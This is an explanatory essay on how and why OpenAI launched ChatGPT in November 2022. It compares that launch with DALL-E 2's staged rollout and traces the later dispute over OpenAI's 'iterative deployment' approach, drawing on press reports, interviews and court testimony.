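The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team put a similar conversational interface on GPT-3.5, an improved version of GPT-3, and trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people rank several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and OpenAI adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI had already used the method for InstructGPT,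 a model trained to follow instructions and released in January 2022.

Early testers of the chatbot were lukewarm. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Kahn (2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*) that people weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI tried building specialist chatbots for professionals instead, but lacked the right training data. According to a Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), the company shelved the general chatbot that autumn and returned to it in November, after the specialist versions had failed to catch on internally.

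By then OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-4, which it planned to release in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November, an executive told staff to release a chatbot with the older model in two weeks, according to a column by Kevin Roose of The New York Times (reprinted in Picciano, 2023, *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*). Some executives feared that a rival would launch a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and they thought feedback on the old model would help them improve the new one.

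According to Pedro Doria's wiki, chapter 11 of Hao's *Empire of AI* describes rumours in autumn 2022 that a rival, Anthropic, was preparing a chatbot. Anthropic did not release its chatbot, Claude, until March 2023, so OpenAI had more time than it feared.

Altman gave a different reason in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025. He thought that if GPT-4 and a chat interface arrived together, newcomers would feel that a computer was passing for a human. He wanted to introduce the interface first, with a weaker model. Most colleagues disagreed because they did not think GPT-3.5 was good enough, but Altman recalled that "finally I just said, 'Let's do it'".

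Two researchers who worked on ChatGPT, Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, remembered the decision differently. They told The Verge that co-founder John Schulman had the deciding vote and that Altman was also in favour. Altman's memory of the timing is doubtful too. He thought the decision came shortly after Thanksgiving (24 November), but the team had cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to prepare for the launch.

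All these accounts describe a disagreement over whether the chatbot was good enough to impress anyone. None describes safety staff arguing for a delay, as Hao says they did over DALL-E 2. One reason may be that some safety staff did not know about the launch. Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened. However, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, said that "everybody at OpenAI" had tried to break the model. He may have been exaggerating, or people may have tested the chatbot without knowing when it would come out.

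The board did not know either, according to former director Helen Toner, who testified in Musk v. Altman that directors learned of the launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). So the nonprofit's directors, who had the formal power to stop a release, had no chance to consider this one.

Hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to matter much. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. DALL-E 2 had taken two and a half months, but OpenAI limited who could join throughout that time.

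### The two launches compared

| | DALL-E 2 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Research preview | Research preview |
| Testing before launch | 23 outside researchers in a red team | Red teams inside and outside OpenAI; about 50 friends and family members |
| First users | About 200 trusted people | Anyone who signed up |
| Price | Free for 105 days, then paid credits beyond a monthly allowance | Free; optional $20-a-month subscription from February 2023 |
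| Filters | Filtered training data, blocked prompts, checks on pictures | Training to refuse harmful requests; automatic warnings and blocks |
| Monitoring | Human review of flagged pictures; account closures | Monitoring of use; a form for reporting bad answers |
| Time from preview to open access | 175 days | None |

OpenAI kept the label, the direct relationship with the public and the stated aim of learning from use. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems. It asked users to report harmful answers and content-filter mistakes, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits.

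The label had justified limits on who could use DALL-E 2 and what they could do with the pictures. For ChatGPT, which was open to the public, it mainly kept expectations low, so faults that would be unacceptable in a finished product could be tolerated. Fedus told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the team did not want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". Sandhini Agarwal said that the risk "felt fine" for a research preview.

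OpenAI dropped the waiting list and the gradual growth in users for ChatGPT. Its builders said the underlying technology was not new. GPT-3.5 was already in use, and Leike said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Agarwal said GPT-3.5 also produced all the unwanted outputs that testers found. If the models' months on the API count as an earlier stage of release, the difference between DALL-E 2's 175-day wait for open access and ChatGPT's immediate release is smaller than it looks.

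Schulman said that ChatGPT "should be good to go" if it was more factual and safer than the language models already available, and OpenAI's limited evaluations suggested that it was. This standard is clearer than any OpenAI published for DALL-E 2, but it is easy to meet because the faults of existing models count as acceptable. It also measures the risk of each answer without considering how many more people will be getting answers.

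The number of users mattered a great deal. Schulman said ChatGPT's raw abilities did not differ much from those of earlier models, but it was easier to use. School districts, including New York City's, soon banned it to keep students from handing in its work as their own. A student could have done the same with GPT-3 a year earlier, but few would have signed up for a developer's tool to write an essay.

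OpenAI limited DALL-E 2, which could do something new, to a few people, but it released ChatGPT, which could do little that was new, to everyone. The new capability in autumn 2022 was GPT-4, which OpenAI was slower to release. Altman recalled that it finished training in about August, and it came out the following March.

Low expectations may also explain why OpenAI thought a waiting list unnecessary. A waiting list rations computing power as well as limiting misuse, and OpenAI had little reason to ration a service that it expected to attract 50,000 people. The launch overwhelmed OpenAI's servers within hours.

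### Evidence that DALL-E 2 influenced the launch

The most direct reported link is that some OpenAI executives found DALL-E 2's safeguards heavy-handed and paternalistic, according to three people Roose spoke to. One of them was Altman, who believed users should be able to choose a stricter or looser chatbot. OpenAI then gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion.

Roose does not quote anyone saying that the DALL-E 2 experience caused the later decision about ChatGPT, but a link is plausible because Altman was involved in both and they came only months apart. The experience would have influenced what ChatGPT could say rather than how quickly OpenAI released it.

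DALL-E 2 also gave OpenAI practice at running a service for the public. The summary on Pedro Doria's wiki calls it "a rehearsal for consumer AI". By 3 November 2022, more than 3 million people were using it to make over 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). OpenAI said there that it had built what it learned about safety into the tools it was offering developers, such as filters for gore and hate symbols in pictures. Those filters would be little use in a chatbot, but experience with sign-ups, heavy traffic and complaints would have carried over more easily.

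The lesson Altman said he took from DALL-E was about demand. In December 2022, he described its success with "regular people" to MIT Technology Review. That success could have encouraged him to try a chatbot on the same public. At an event in January 2023, he said he would have expected ChatGPT to get about a tenth of the attention it received, which was still more than most of his staff had predicted. But OpenAI as a whole seems not to have taken DALL-E 2 as its guide, since employees guessed that a free service would draw only 10,000 to 50,000 users when the company already had 3 million.

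OpenAI and ChatGPT's builders gave more credit to the company's language models than to DALL-E 2. In the launch post, OpenAI said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its system for writing computer code, had informed the safeguards. It did not mention DALL-E 2. The omission is unsurprising in a passage about text safety, but it means the best document from the time does not support a strong claim of influence. The builders who spoke to Heaven also compared ChatGPT with a language model, InstructGPT.

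Altman also did not mention DALL-E 2 when he told Stratechery where the idea for ChatGPT came from. He said OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot even before it offered GPT-3 to businesses in 2020, and later noticed that developers liked chatting with its models on a page meant for testing them. On this account, OpenAI would have wanted a chatbot even if it had never made an image generator.

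Competition better explains the timing. Besides the rumour about Anthropic, the evidence includes an email Altman sent to the board on 1 October 2022, three days after DALL-E 2 opened to everyone. In the email, which came out in Musk v. Altman and which Willison quotes, Altman proposed releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", and thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion that August.

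The Forbes report also lists Stable Diffusion among the developments that preceded OpenAI's decision to revive its chatbot, which suggests a less direct influence. OpenAI had opened its image generator slowly, and other companies offered cheaper or less restricted ones before it had finished. Executives could have concluded that a slow opening mostly helps competitors. This is inferred from the order of events, but it fits Altman's email well.

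OpenAI may also have launched ChatGPT to help it raise money. Kahn noted that the company was raising a large sum from investors around the time of the launch, and that it called the timing a coincidence. But OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT, so impressing investors was probably not the main reason for the launch.

The coming release of GPT-4 helps explain why OpenAI launched ChatGPT with an older model. Doing so let the company establish an early position, collect feedback and keep testing GPT-4. If it had worried only about being beaten, it might have hurried out GPT-4 instead. Altman's wish to spare the public a sudden shock also fits this explanation, although he described it more than two years later, when it made the decision look far-sighted.

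DALL-E 2 probably affected the form of the ChatGPT launch more than the decision to launch. It had accustomed OpenAI to offering the public an unfinished system as research. OpenAI did so again in November 2022, with no waiting list, mostly because of its rivals and its own language models.

### Iterative deployment after ChatGPT

In February 2023, Altman made the broader case for releasing AI gradually in an essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He put more weight on what everyone else learns from the use of AI than OpenAI's March 2022 paper on its lessons from GPT-3, which had mostly been about what the company learns. He argued that releasing increasingly capable systems one after another would give people and governments time to understand them, adjust the economy and make rules, whereas they might get only one chance to respond if a very powerful system arrived suddenly. He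 also acknowledged that the risks of releasing models, including speeding up an unsafe race, could one day outweigh the benefits.

ChatGPT's release gives this argument some support. Schools and lawmakers began dealing with chatbots while the technology was still, in Altman's words, "incredibly limited". OpenAI also learned from the release. Schulman admitted to Heaven that he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and said that better choices of training data could have reduced the problem. But OpenAI learned less about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Agarwal said the company had not missed these, though the number of users made them more urgent.

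However, the launch was hardly gradual, since ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months. The growth hardened opinions on both sides inside OpenAI. Hao told Hendrix that commercially minded staff saw proof of what they could sell, while those worried about catastrophic risk saw the abuse and unexpected uses as proof that the company should slow down.

The main objection is that a release also changes what competitors do. A New York Times investigation, quoted by New Savanna (2023), found that Google and other large companies had similar technology, but that fears of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed them. After ChatGPT came out, those fears mattered less. The newspaper interviewed more than 80 executives and researchers, so its account is stronger evidence of a race than the order of launches alone. Google declared a "code red" and released its chatbot,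 Bard, in March 2023. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom".

OpenAI's defenders can answer that someone else would have gone first. Its executives feared this, and a start-up with less to lose than Google might well have done it. But any company in a race can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none has a reason to wait.

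A release is also hard to undo, even when the model stays on the company's own computers. Meta had withdrawn Galactica, a language model for science, after three days of criticism that same November. OpenAI could have switched off ChatGPT just as easily, but Google would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot.

The argument over OpenAI's record resumed in March 2025, when the company published *How we think about safety and alignment*. Nolan (2025) reported the dispute in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. OpenAI now expected AGI to arrive through continuous progress rather than in one sudden leap. It attributed its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to its older view, that a company had to practice for the leap by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power".

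Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, disputed this account. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, making it an early case of iterative deployment, and that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden leap. Brundage was defending his own work, but OpenAI's statements from 2019 mostly support him. OpenAI warned then of misuses, such as spam and phishing, that people could attempt with the existing model. His account simplifies the history slightly, since OpenAI didn't adopt the plan of releasing larger and larger versions until three months after it first withheld the model.

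Brundage was more worried about what the new history would justify. He thought it put the burden of proof on people who raise concerns, so that without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, OpenAI would "just keep shipping". According to Hao, safety staff had faced the same difficulty over DALL-E 2.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them small. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another. A further difficulty is that a small technical change can have a very large effect, as ChatGPT's did once it came with a convenient interface. Nolan noted that OpenAI's post did not mention "staged deployment", the approach OpenAI had taken with DALL-E 2.

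Some of the people who built ChatGPT later became more cautious about fast releases. In 2023, Leike had stressed how hard it is to foresee problems before a system is in use. He resigned in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Nick Turley, ChatGPT's head of product, stayed, but told The Verge that he wanted to release AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, "as gradually as possible".
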